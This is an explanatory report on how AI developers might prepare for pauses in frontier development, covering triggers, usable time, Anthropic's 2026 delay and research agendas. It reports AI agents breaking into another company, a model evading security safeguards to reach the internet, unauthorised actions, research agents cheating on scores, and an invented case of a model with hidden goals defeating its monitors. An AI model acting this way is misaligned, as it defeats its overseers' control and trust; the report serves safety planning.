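# Preparing in advance for a pause in frontier AI development

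## What a frontier pause is and what preparing for one means

A pause in frontier AI development is a deliberate stop or delay of some part of the work that produces the most capable general AI models of the day. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do this work and are known as frontier developers. The idea of a pause became widely known in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asking AI companies to stop for six months. *Pause For Thought*, a survey of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that when forecasters and activists debated pausing later that year, the organisers could find nobody to defend the plain six-month version. The objection was that everyone would be more or less where they had started once the six months ended.

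That objection raises the practical question of what a company must have ready on the day it pauses if the pause is to make its systems any safer.

### What can stop

A frontier model passes through four stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model learns from a very large body of data over months on enormous computing clusters. In reinforcement learning (RL) training, the second stage, the model attempts tasks, such as writing a working program, and the training rewards it for success. The company's own staff then use the model, often before any customer sees it, for work that includes research on the next model. Finally, the company releases the model to customers or the general public. The stages overlap a good deal, since a developer may keep training a model it already sells while it pretrains the successor.

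A company can halt any one of these and leave the rest running, and each choice reduces a different danger. Halting release keeps a model away from outsiders who might misuse it, but the company can still use it internally, and a thief can still copy its weights (the learned numbers that make it up). A company that halts pretraining can still sell its existing models and improve them with RL training. Halting RL training leaves a model's abilities roughly where they are, although better tools and prompting can still improve its performance. Restrictions on internal use matter most to people who worry about AI speeding up AI research, or about a model misbehaving on the company's own computers.

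Two AI companies paused parts of their frontier work in 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI paused model training after its agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, stopped the general release of new advanced models, and set a 14-day wait before newly trained models may help with research on later ones.

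### Who stops

Each of those companies acted alone. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which Carlsmith wrote in a personal capacity while working at Anthropic, calls the basic move "burning a lead". A lead is the time by which a developer is ahead of its nearest rival, so it is roughly how long the developer can stop without losing its place. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that only a few months often separate the leading American companies and that Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to 12 months, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. A company that stops for longer than its lead is, in Carlsmith's terms, dropping out of the race. It may have good reasons to do so, but the companies still in the race would still pose the risk it wanted to avoid.

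A coordinated pause could last much longer, but it is much harder to arrange. In June 2026, Anthropic said that several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and that each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped (Quartz, 2026). The company pointed out that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer who secretly continues may gain the lead.

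Axios likens this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks this comparison may make the situation look harder than it is. He imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if you get there first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither of you rushes. If your rival rushes, you have a strong reason to rush too. But if your rival holds back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, and the prize may well not justify that. The numbers are only illustrative, and a party that doesn't believe in the danger will rush regardless. But in this scenario each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, so a credible way to check whether the other is holding back could change what both do.

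Pacing, a milder proposal than a pause, means using deliberate limits to slow frontier development without stopping it altogether. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to take adequate time to make their models safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he says he does not mean halting training. Daniel Eth, quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to declining to strap a rocket engine to a car already doing 65 miles an hour.

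The distinction between slowing and pausing is unclear in practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, but he also announces that Anthropic was holding back a training run, which is a pause of one stage in the ordinary sense. The label matters little to a company deciding what to prepare. Whether it slows or stops, it gains some weeks or months and has to decide how to use them, which Amodei says was always the question about slowing AI.

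### Rules for stopping and starting again

Developers that foresee a pause usually write it as a conditional commitment. Karnofsky (2024), who has helped get companies to adopt these "if-then commitments," describes their general form: if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the company will delay deployment if it has to. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), such commitments appeal because they let companies and governments prepare for dangers that models do not yet pose, without slowing the technology more than necessary.

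To guard against self-replication, for example, a developer could test a model on each step it would need to complete to copy itself onto other computers and keep running there. The developer might decide that if a model completes 80% of these tasks with 80% reliability, it will stop work on more capable models until it can show that its models will not escape in this way. The test result is the trigger, the finding or event that starts a pause. The restart criterion is what the developer has to show before work resumes.

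A safety framework is a developer's published policy containing its rules of this kind. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organisation METR, compares the frameworks of a dozen companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The elements it identifies include capability thresholds, security for model weights, limits on how people can use a model, and conditions for halting deployment plans. Real pauses have been less orderly than those the frameworks describe. OpenAI's training pause followed a break-in, while Mathur reports that Amodei said neither an incident nor any credible concern about one had prompted Anthropic's November delay.

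A pause rule can fail in how it starts a pause or in how it ends one. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that someone writing such a rule in 2020 would have chosen behaviour that looks deceptive or misaligned as grounds for stopping. Models have since shown that behaviour or come close to it, and development went on. A trigger that sounds alarming years ahead may seem routine by the time it is met. A commentary from the National University of Singapore (NUS) criticised Anthropic's June call for a coordinated pause because it had no exit criteria: "a pause toward what, exactly?" Without such criteria, a company can restart whenever the pressure becomes uncomfortable, or find that it has no agreed grounds for restarting.

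### Stopping now or stopping later

An if-then rule puts the pause in the future, and some people find that perverse. If the danger is real, why not stop today?

The best argument for waiting is that alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, goes better with advanced models to experiment on, so researchers would learn less during an early pause. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense for this reason, and compares studying that year's models to doing human psychology on bacteria. *Pause For Thought* describes a "surgical pause", which begins just before AI becomes dangerous and lasts almost exactly as long as the lead over the nearest rival. If that rival is two years behind, the pause lasts slightly less than two years.

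An early stop also has drawbacks that grow while it lasts. Chips keep improving, so developers can jump forward when it ends instead of advancing in steps and fixing problems along the way. *Pause For Thought* calls this a compute overhang. The most safety-minded companies are also the most likely to comply, so they lose ground to those that don't.

A rule that takes effect only when a danger appears also has political advantages. Nobody has to give up what they are doing now, and people who consider the danger remote lose little by signing it. If evidence of the danger does arrive, it should strengthen the will to stop, and the later pause may last longer as a result.

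Holden Karnofsky, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2023, gave the political argument great weight that year. His wife is the president of Anthropic, an interest he declared. He wrote that if everyone shared his view of the risks, the world would pause immediately, and the pause would cover chip production and better algorithms as well as larger models. Since not everyone did, he worried that a campaign for an immediate stop might produce only a partial one, such as a temporary ban on large training runs that let chips and algorithms keep improving and then ended in a burst of very fast progress. He thought conditional rules were a good compromise with people who disagreed with him, though he did not think companies' own rules could replace regulation. He thought the most valuable step was getting people to agree that a pause needs preparing for at all, since they could revise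 the conditions later.

He also saw early on that some safeguards cannot be rushed. He thought information security was inadequate and could take years to build up, and that alignment might depend on scientific breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict. He put the chance of transformative AI arriving within a few years at more than 10%, and he did not think sufficient protections could realistically be ready in time if it did.

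Critics of waiting draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. *AI pause the case for ASAP* argues that a pause takes time to carry out, that AI keeps getting more dangerous in the meantime, and that the decisive moment is a bad time to try something for the first time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by hard negotiation with China, because he thinks that making the risk very small will take many years and that the American lead is much shorter than that. *Pause For Thought* concedes a flaw in the surgical pause, which is that developers may not know when they are on the verge of dangerous AI or how big their lead is.

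The argument that a later pause would give researchers better material seems strong, but a developer that accepts it will stop when dangerous capabilities are close and rivals perhaps closer. Spending a month getting organised would be riskiest then. Anyone who prefers a conditional pause therefore has more reason to prepare than someone who would stop today. A reader who replied to *AI pause the case for ASAP* expected the best time for a pause to be more than a year away, but still thought it urgent to make good plans for verifying one.

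### Time, and being able to use it

A pause only provides time. People still have to find the flaws in a model and close the security holes in a network, and they can do so only if they know what to work on, have the tools, and have permission to begin. Rivals and investors largely decide how long the pause can last, so a company that spends a week arguing about priorities loses a week of safety work and can't extend the pause to recover it. The strongest version of the argument for preparing is that a pause is useful only to the extent that people can do this work from the first day.

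Suppose a company has 2% of its researchers on safety and decides overnight to raise that to half. The newcomers need projects, and colleagues who know the field well enough to tell a good result from a bad one. Until they have both, the company has halted development but gains little from the pause. If this start-up time lasts two weeks, it uses up a third of a six-week pause. Other preparations, called long-lead items, take longer than the pause is likely to last, so a company that begins one on the day it stops will restart before it is finished.

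The claim is weaker for longer pauses. If governments agreed to stop for several years, many people outside the frontier companies would start working on making AI safe, some because a lot of money would depend on it, and two confused months at the start would hardly matter. A company that stopped alone, with a lead of a few months, could not spare that time.

People who write about readiness usually name five preparations. The first is a research agenda, a list of safety projects specific enough to start at once. The second is evaluation tools, the tests a developer needs to recognise when a model is dangerous enough to trigger a pause and, later, to justify a restart by showing that the repair has worked. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants the extra time for alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside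 a model), more testing and better-run operations, and much of this falls under the first two preparations. The third, security, is mainly about protecting model weights and is the standard example of work that takes longer than a pause would last. The fourth is staff and company arrangements, which settle who may order a pause, who moves to which job when it comes, and how the company pays its bills in the meantime. The fifth is a working relationship with government, because officials who first hear of the danger on the day of the pause can do little in the following weeks to hold rivals back.

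## How much of a pause is usable time

A company has to pay for these preparations before it knows whether it will pause, so it helps to know how much time they save. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate.

### Start-up time and working time

If a pause lasts P weeks and a piece of safety work takes s weeks to start up, the usable part of the pause is P − s weeks, or zero if start-up takes longer than the pause. If the work itself then takes w weeks, the company finishes it before restarting development only if s + w is no more than P.

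Suppose a company assigns 100 people to safety work during a six-week pause. If they can all start immediately, it gets 600 person-weeks of work. If they need three weeks to get started, it gets 300, and it would have to pause for nine weeks to get the full 600. Shortening the start-up time by a week adds as much safety work as extending the pause by a week, without giving rivals another week to catch up.

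The same three weeks matter much less in a long pause:

| Length of pause | Useful weeks | Person-weeks from 100 people | Share of the pause lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 6 weeks | 3 | 300 | 50% |
| 12 weeks | 9 | 900 | 25% |
| 52 weeks | 49 | 4,900 | 6% |

Counting lost person-weeks understates the loss when work is worth little until it is finished. Suppose a pause lasts six weeks and a new monitoring system takes four weeks to build. A company that is ready when the pause begins has the system running with two weeks to spare. A company that needs three weeks to start up loses half its labour, and its system is only three-quarters built and not yet working when the pause ends.

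A project with a long lead time is even harder to fit into a pause. If a security project needs three weeks to start up and another 26 to complete, it takes 29 weeks in all, so a company must begin it 23 weeks before a six-week pause to finish by the end. Extra staff may shorten the work, but they can't do much about a late hardware delivery or an experiment that depends on the result of another. A company that begins such a project on the first day of its pause will have to extend the pause, restart without the safeguard, or keep the riskiest work stopped while the rest resumes.

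Anthropic did the last of these in the summer of 2026. After its models took unauthorised actions, it paused the higher-risk environments in the RL training of its pre-release models (environments are simulated settings where a model practises tasks). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of this training resumed after several weeks, but some high-risk environments stayed off because they still needed a manual review or updated monitoring tools. A partial restart like this limits the damage if a tool is late, provided the developer can tell the risky work from the rest.

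The length of a pause is also a poor measure of what it has produced. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that companies need to use the extra time to put serious preventative controls in place, and that these "still seem to be missing."

### Anthropic's delay from November to January

Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run is a good case for trying this calculation because the company gave a length, a purpose and rough staff numbers. On 30 November 2026, Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks and moved the start of the run from November to January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he said Anthropic had decided to require more security and better alignment for its next generation of models than it had at the time.

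Anthropic was reassigning staff as well as changing dates. Mathur reports that dozens of technical employees had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from RL training, pretraining and inference (running trained models). More than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were now following them. The company was also improving its training data and moving its most sensitive models to restricted computing clusters, and it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

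Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research and development continued during the delay, while the general release of some frontier models had to wait for better systems to detect and prevent misuse. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

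How much of the six weeks the newcomers could use depends on how long they took to move and learn their new jobs. If the delay is exactly six weeks and ends in January, the original starting date was 20 November or later, so at most ten days of the delay had passed when Amodei wrote that more than 100 people were still moving. A hundred people would supply 600 person-weeks over the full six weeks, or 400 if each lost two weeks to moving and learning the new job. The two weeks are an assumption, because Anthropic has not said how long its staff took to settle in. An engineer who already runs the company's clusters could probably help to secure them fairly quickly, but would need longer to become a useful alignment researcher.

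Anthropic also knew about its own pause in advance. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company's stock market prospectus, filed on 26 October, already said Anthropic had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. If that is the same delay, as Tech Trenches takes it to be, Anthropic had at least three weeks to get organised before the original starting date. A company that stops because of a break-in gets no such notice, so getting organised would probably take up more of its pause.

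Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can know much about the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and the company alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. The article still accepts that something moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That seems a fair reading, so the value of P in this example comes from the company's own account. The blog thezvi raises a related doubt about Amodei's promise to stop if he ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, saying that he does not explain why he expects he would notice this and then stop.

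### Safety work done and danger delayed

A pause can be useful in two ways, which Carlsmith calls safety progress (getting better at making AI safe) and capability restraint (holding back the development of dangerous abilities). Person-weeks measure effort towards safety progress. Capability restraint depends on how long the pause delays dangerous capabilities, and a company can do well on one while achieving very little on the other.

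Anthropic's delay seems to be a case of this. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modeled how AI progress would respond to different ways of slowing it. Lifland reports that in this model, delaying the pretraining run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay.

The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research and development continues, which is probably why the number is so small. Researchers can spend the six weeks testing ideas on smaller models and improving the training methods for the large run. They can also keep improving existing models. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The group also made estimates for a different measure, a waiting period before new models may help with AI research. He describes those estimates as highly uncertain medians of wide distributions, and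 the figure for the pretraining delay deserves at least as much caution.

Amodei's account allows for a larger effect. According to UA.News, he acknowledges in a note to his essay that smaller-scale research will recover some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. This may be compatible with Lifland's figure, because a particular model could arrive several weeks late while the abilities people worry about, which don't depend on a single training run, arrive only a few days late. But if Lifland's figure is even roughly right, the case for this delay depends almost entirely on what the reassigned staff get done.

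Pauses differ in how much they slow capabilities and how much time they add for safety work. If a developer stopped all its research for six weeks, its capabilities would fall behind schedule even if the safety teams spent the first three weeks getting set up. If it kept developing models but held finished ones back from customers, it might gain time for testing without slowing capabilities at all.

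Delaying the release of American models may also shrink the American lead by less than the length of the delay. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. Some of them, for example, learn from the outputs of American models or copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American developers held back their models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would go roughly six months without new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk does expect limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research to reduce the American lead. The maximum length of a pause therefore depends on which work stops, as well as on the size of the lead when it begins.

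### A two-month lead in an invented case

In 2026, a participant in an online forum invented a scenario in which Anthropic goes through a much harder pause. The timings are guesses, but the scenario gives some idea of how a company might use the weeks.

In the scenario, Anthropic has a two-month lead and has relied on three reasons for thinking its models safe: they aren't capable of causing a catastrophe, they have no inclination to cause one, and monitoring would catch them if they tried. Then its researchers find that all three have failed for its best model. The model is close to being able to do catastrophic harm on its own, it has dangerous goals, and it reasons in a form that people can't read. The researchers expect the next model to be worse, so the company holds back the current one and doesn't finish the next.

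Staff try the cheapest repairs first. They intervene directly in the model's internal activity. They also assign three copies of an older model to monitor each copy of the new one, which quadruples the cost of running it, but the new model keeps defeating the tool meant to translate its reasoning. Training the model against its bad goals works only in the situations covered by that training. Staff then redo a middle stage of the training with experimental alignment data, but the results are inconclusive because the model can tell when it is being tested and may be hiding a subtler problem.

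Three weeks in, 40% of the company is working on the crisis, and that share is still rising. Further retraining fails. The company's lead is down to one month, and everyone is eager to release one of the versions whose tests were inconclusive.

Part of the lost month is start-up time. Suppose the company has 1,000 employees, and the number working on the crisis rises steadily from zero to 400 over those three weeks. They supply 600 person-weeks of work, half the 1,200 they would have supplied if all 400 had been ready on the first day.

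But the company loses the rest of the month because the repairs don't work, and better preparation might not have changed that. Researchers could have tried some of the methods on earlier models and learned which ones to skip, but they could not have practised on goals that no earlier model had. A well-prepared company might have found out that the repairs don't work only two weeks sooner. That would have left it six weeks of its lead instead of four, which would matter a good deal in this story because the company next seeks help from governments and rivals.

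### Whether preparing is worth the cost

One objection to planning ahead is that the right work depends on what has gone wrong. An attempt to steal model weights calls for security engineers, while a model that behaves well only during tests calls for researchers who can study its internals. A plan written a year earlier may suit neither case. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* includes, in a list of arguments against slowing down, the more general worry that safety work done long before anyone builds the risky system may be nearly useless.

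This is a better argument against doing the research early than against preparing to do it. People will need computer access and permission to leave their current jobs whatever triggers the pause, and a manager can arrange both without knowing what the danger will be. But a detailed research plan goes out of date, and it may even delay the work if staff spend their first week discovering that it no longer applies.

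Preparation also takes people away from safety work that is useful today. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely a pause is and how likely the plan is to fit it. Suppose preparation would save 100 people three weeks each, or 300 person-weeks. If there is a 50% chance of a pause, and a 50% chance that the plan suits whatever triggers it, the expected saving is 75 person-weeks. If a team of ten spent more than seven and a half weeks preparing, the company would have done better to leave them at their usual work.

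In these numbers, which are also illustrative, a week of safety work now counts the same as a week during the pause. Anyone who wants to pause late because researchers will have better models to study should value the later week more and be willing to put more work into preparation. Some preparation, such as building a good monitoring tool, would be useful even without a pause. Anthropic drew its reinforcements mostly from teams that build and run models, which suggests a developer could train such people in advance without taking many safety researchers off their work, although someone would have to teach them.

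The 18,000 security fixes are the best evidence that AI might do enough of the work to make advance preparation unnecessary. Amodei's essay, as quoted in Birchtree's *AI thinks different*, calls the number representative of what AI-driven searches are finding across the industry. *AI thinks different* also reports higher numbers from other companies that used Anthropic's Mythos model to scan their software. Mathur reports that Claude is also speeding up work on in-house replacements for software that Anthropic gets from outside suppliers. AI agents don't need three weeks to change teams, so they could shorten both the start-up and the work that follows. But the number of fixes doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how many weeks of human work the company saved.

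In some pauses, a developer could make little use of this help. Anthropic left some RL environments off in the summer partly because they still needed manual review. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. It would be unwise in that position to let the same model repair the company's defences unsupervised. The company could use an older model, but it would probably get less done.

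AI labour also speeds up AI development. WPXI reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that METR's researchers attributed much of this to help from AI. If rivals have sped up by the same amount, they make as much progress during a three-week start-up now as they would have made in six weeks a year ago. AI would have to halve the start-up time just to keep rivals' progress during it the same as a year ago.

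The AI Futures Project thinks the United States government could already require American companies to pace frontier development with little setup time, although it allows that preparation could help. That may well be right about starting a slowdown, since a legal order can stop a training run quickly. But the order doesn't give the people who were working on the run anything useful to do, so a company under orders faces the same start-up problem as one that stops by choice. The order might still bind the company's rivals and give it a longer pause in which to solve the problem.

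The strongest objection to the case for preparing is that a pause can be worth having even if nobody uses it well. *We're not ready* argues that training even a slightly bigger model adds to the risk while security is weak, because if someone steals the model's weights, later improvements may make it more dangerous than it was when its developer tested it. Nobody can steal a model that hasn't been trained, so Anthropic's six-week delay protects against theft of the new model for those six weeks, whether or not the reassigned engineers accomplish anything.

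A pause can therefore be useful even if people can't start work on the first day. A long halt to most frontier research would delay dangerous capabilities even if the company were badly organised. But delaying one training run by six weeks keeps only that run's weights out of reach for that time and, on Lifland's estimate, delays the wider danger by a few days. Most of the value of this shorter pause has to come from the safety work, and a three-week start-up would use up half the time available for it.

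## A research agenda that can start on the first day

An engineer who moves to a safety team on the first day of a pause needs a project to start that day. If the company has only a list of topics, such as interpretability or monitoring, someone still has to turn each topic into an experiment, find the data and argue for the chips to run it on. An agenda is ready when people have done that work before the pause.

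### What goes into it

The core of the agenda is a ranked list of projects, each with a named lead. The projects are ranked because the newcomers won't all arrive at once, and the first twenty should work on whatever the company most wants finished. For each project, the lead writes down which models it needs (often including versions saved partway through training), what data it needs, and which test cases will show whether it has worked. The company reserves computing power for the project and agrees on a stopping rule for when the lead should give up and free the people for other work.

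In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research suggests that researchers go through 100 million real responses from a model and count how often it does something like scheming, which means pretending to cooperate while pursuing its own goals. He thinks this would take little effort for what it would reveal, but it requires access to a lot of data from real use. A company that had already settled the privacy rules and drawn the sample could start counting on the first day, and avoid a legal review that might otherwise take two weeks.

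Stopping rules are harder to write. On its alignment blog, Anthropic describes a loop in which researchers respond to signs of misalignment by quickly identifying the rough cause, rewinding the fine-tuning (the later training that shapes a model's behaviour) as far as needed, and trying again. If they keep failing in consistent ways, they change plans and try to explain why alignment doesn't seem tractable. That is sensible, but "keep failing" could mean three attempts or thirty. In the invented crisis described earlier, a company with a two-month lead spent a month on one repair after another. A limit of, say, three retraining attempts or ten days would have made the company seek outside help with more of its lead left.

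### Which projects suit which trigger

The right first projects depend on why the company has stopped. The table lists four possible triggers and one plausible set of projects for each.

| Trigger | Search past records | Run fresh tests | Limit access | Work specific to this trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of misalignment | Find when the behaviour began and where else it occurred | Compare saved versions of the model to see which training stage introduced it | Take the model off work it could sabotage | Find the cause, rewind the training and retrain |
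| Dangerous misuse capability | Check whether any user has already exploited it | Measure how much the model helps an attacker, with and without safeguards | Restrict the capability to vetted users | Build filters that block the dangerous requests |
| Stolen weights | Trace what the thief copied, and when | Measure what the model can do once a thief removes its safeguards | Close the accounts and machines the thief used | Repair the breach and warn those at risk from the stolen model |
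| Rapid automation of AI research | Find out which research tasks AI did and how well people checked them | Measure how much the newest model speeds up research | Keep the newest model out of work on its successor | Have people re-check the most important AI-written code and results |

All four triggers call for a search of past records, fresh tests and limits on access, so these are worth preparing first. The company needs searchable logs, tests that run on any saved version of a model, and access controls that someone on duty can tighten within hours. Leaving the logs until last would be a mistake, because researchers can write a new test during a pause but can't recover records the company never kept.

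The overlap isn't complete, because investigators trace a theft mainly through network logs and misalignment mainly through transcripts of what the model wrote and did. A company needs both kinds of record, and probably different people to read them. But staff can begin the shared projects before they know exactly what has gone wrong. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, the break-in was arguably evidence of both misalignment and a dangerous hacking ability. OpenAI would have needed the work in the first three columns whichever row it chose. Work in the last column can still deserve an early start if it takes a long time, as security repairs often do.

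### Published lists and the time they assume

Several people have published lists that could supply the projects, and the lists differ a good deal in how much time they assume.

Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, wrote *The Checklist* (2024) before the company's 2026 pauses. He assumed that AI able to replace people in any remote job would probably arrive by the end of the decade, and that much more capable systems might follow within a few months or years. He scheduled most of the safety work before AI could replace remote workers. His plan lists no tasks for its final stage because he hoped none would remain by then.

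One of his early tasks is preparing to pause. He thought strategic planning could determine whether a pause did fatal or recoverable damage to Anthropic's finances and morale. Separate tactical preparation would let the company stop quickly without technical or logistical problems. He expected engineers' time to be scarce at the critical stage, because Anthropic would probably not trust its models to change its systems freely.

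Bowman also suggested a way to rank projects. The company would keep a few detailed drafts of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use, and favour research likely to contribute to one of them. That would be a good start on an agenda, but most of his items are goals, and somebody would still have to design the experiments.

Hobbhahn assumes much less time. He imagines a company that expects to have AI as good as a top researcher by 2027 and will accept no more than a three-month delay. He also assumes no major breakthroughs in alignment, so his top priorities are mostly improvements to existing tools. He wants developers to keep models' written reasoning readable and honest, monitor that reasoning closely, and develop controls that would hold even if a model were scheming. He ranks basic interpretability research lower because he considers it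 too risky a bet when time is short.

He also wants companies to decide in advance what evidence of scheming would lead them to do nothing, retrain the model or throw it away. This would save time in the kind of pause that the first row of the table describes. He calls the plan a sketch and says each part could fill a 50-page report. He admits it may be inconsistent, since a company that refuses to pause for more than three months might also refuse to pay extra for readable reasoning.

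In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, grades plans by how much time and political will are available.

- Plan A has strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work.
- Plan B has one to three years, which the American government secures.
- Plan C has the two to nine months by which a leading company is ahead.
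- Plan D has a small team inside a company, with limited computing power.
- Plan E has almost no dedicated effort.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are his own judgements, but they show how much he thinks time and effort matter. A six-week pause is shorter than the smallest lead in Plan C, although a company could use its lead for several pauses. Under Plan C, the company tries only to hand safety work over quickly to AI systems trustworthy enough to continue it, and Greenblatt accepts that the handover may be "janky".

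Plan D matters to people outside the companies too. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris imagines about ten safety staff at a careless developer and points out that many more people worried about the risk will work elsewhere. He suggests that outsiders prepare research that the ten can bring in and use. An outside group can write the project descriptions and build the test cases, though it can't reserve a company's chips.

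A more radical way to prepare is to write research proposals for AI to carry out. Hobbhahn suggests that researchers might do better to write 100 proposals for future AI systems than to run many experiments themselves, though he says he hasn't thought the idea through. Vladimir_Nesov similarly argues in *Short Timelines don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* that even very incomplete agendas are worth writing, since future AI could take them up. How much this would help depends on what AI can do with a research problem it is given.

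### How fast AI can work through the list

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten failures that already had good measurements, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). For each failure, they picked a small open model to repair and three to five benchmarks (standard tests) to measure progress.

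Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the results the others posted, then proposed a training method. After an automated monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

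The score on each benchmark is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closes:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions. With two benchmarks, a method that closes 40% of one gap and 10% of the other scores 20%, where an ordinary average would give it 25%. A method must improve every benchmark to score above zero, so an agent can't win by learning the quirks of one test. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

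The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top methods also beat the untrained models on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. The comparison favors the agents, because the people could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the agents had very little to beat. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest either. They suggest that people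 choose the benchmarks and refine the promising methods that agents find.

Even so, a six-week pause has room for 21 of these 48-hour runs one after another, and a company could run many at once. The training takes little compute, since 150 attempts of 30 minutes each come to 75 hours on a single chip. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

A trial on a much larger model was also encouraging. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 ways to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best method reached 65% on an alignment audit, while the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for that same audit, so the result is weaker evidence than success on a hidden test would be.

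This speed depended on preparation. The researchers had validated each benchmark before the agents began. When agents worked against only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalise. A company that wants to use agents this way in a pause therefore needs several validated tests for each failure, including at least one that the agents never see. It also needs to watch for cheating, which the researchers found in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating agents resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, but some tried to disguise forbidden training data.

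A new failure may have no benchmark for agents to improve against. Some failures may also appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, so each attempt would take far longer than 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues did not check whether their repairs would survive extensive RL training on other tasks, which matters because a developer will probably want to resume that training when the pause ends.

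*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) raises the more worrying possibility that AI agents could produce convincing alignment research with serious errors that nobody notices, even if the agents weren't trying to sabotage it. Much of alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks, where neither people nor AI can easily tell whether an answer is right. The company would then fail to align its next model while believing it had succeeded. In a pause, that could be worse than an unfinished project, because the company would resume development with unwarranted confidence.

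Human researchers would therefore probably be most useful in a pause if they worked on the problems that lack a good test. They could write the missing test and then hand the problem to agents, or they might find that no simple test captures it.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Small repairs may need few chips, but retraining a frontier model takes many, and a safety team can't use computing power the company won't give it. OpenAI's Superalignment team is a warning. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, and said it was dedicating 20% of its computing power to the effort over four years.

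Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company never delivered. Quartz, relaying the report, said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's budget never came close to 20%. According to OODA Loop, OpenAI's refusals to provide even a fraction of the promised amount blocked the team's work and were among the issues that led several members to resign. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders left. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

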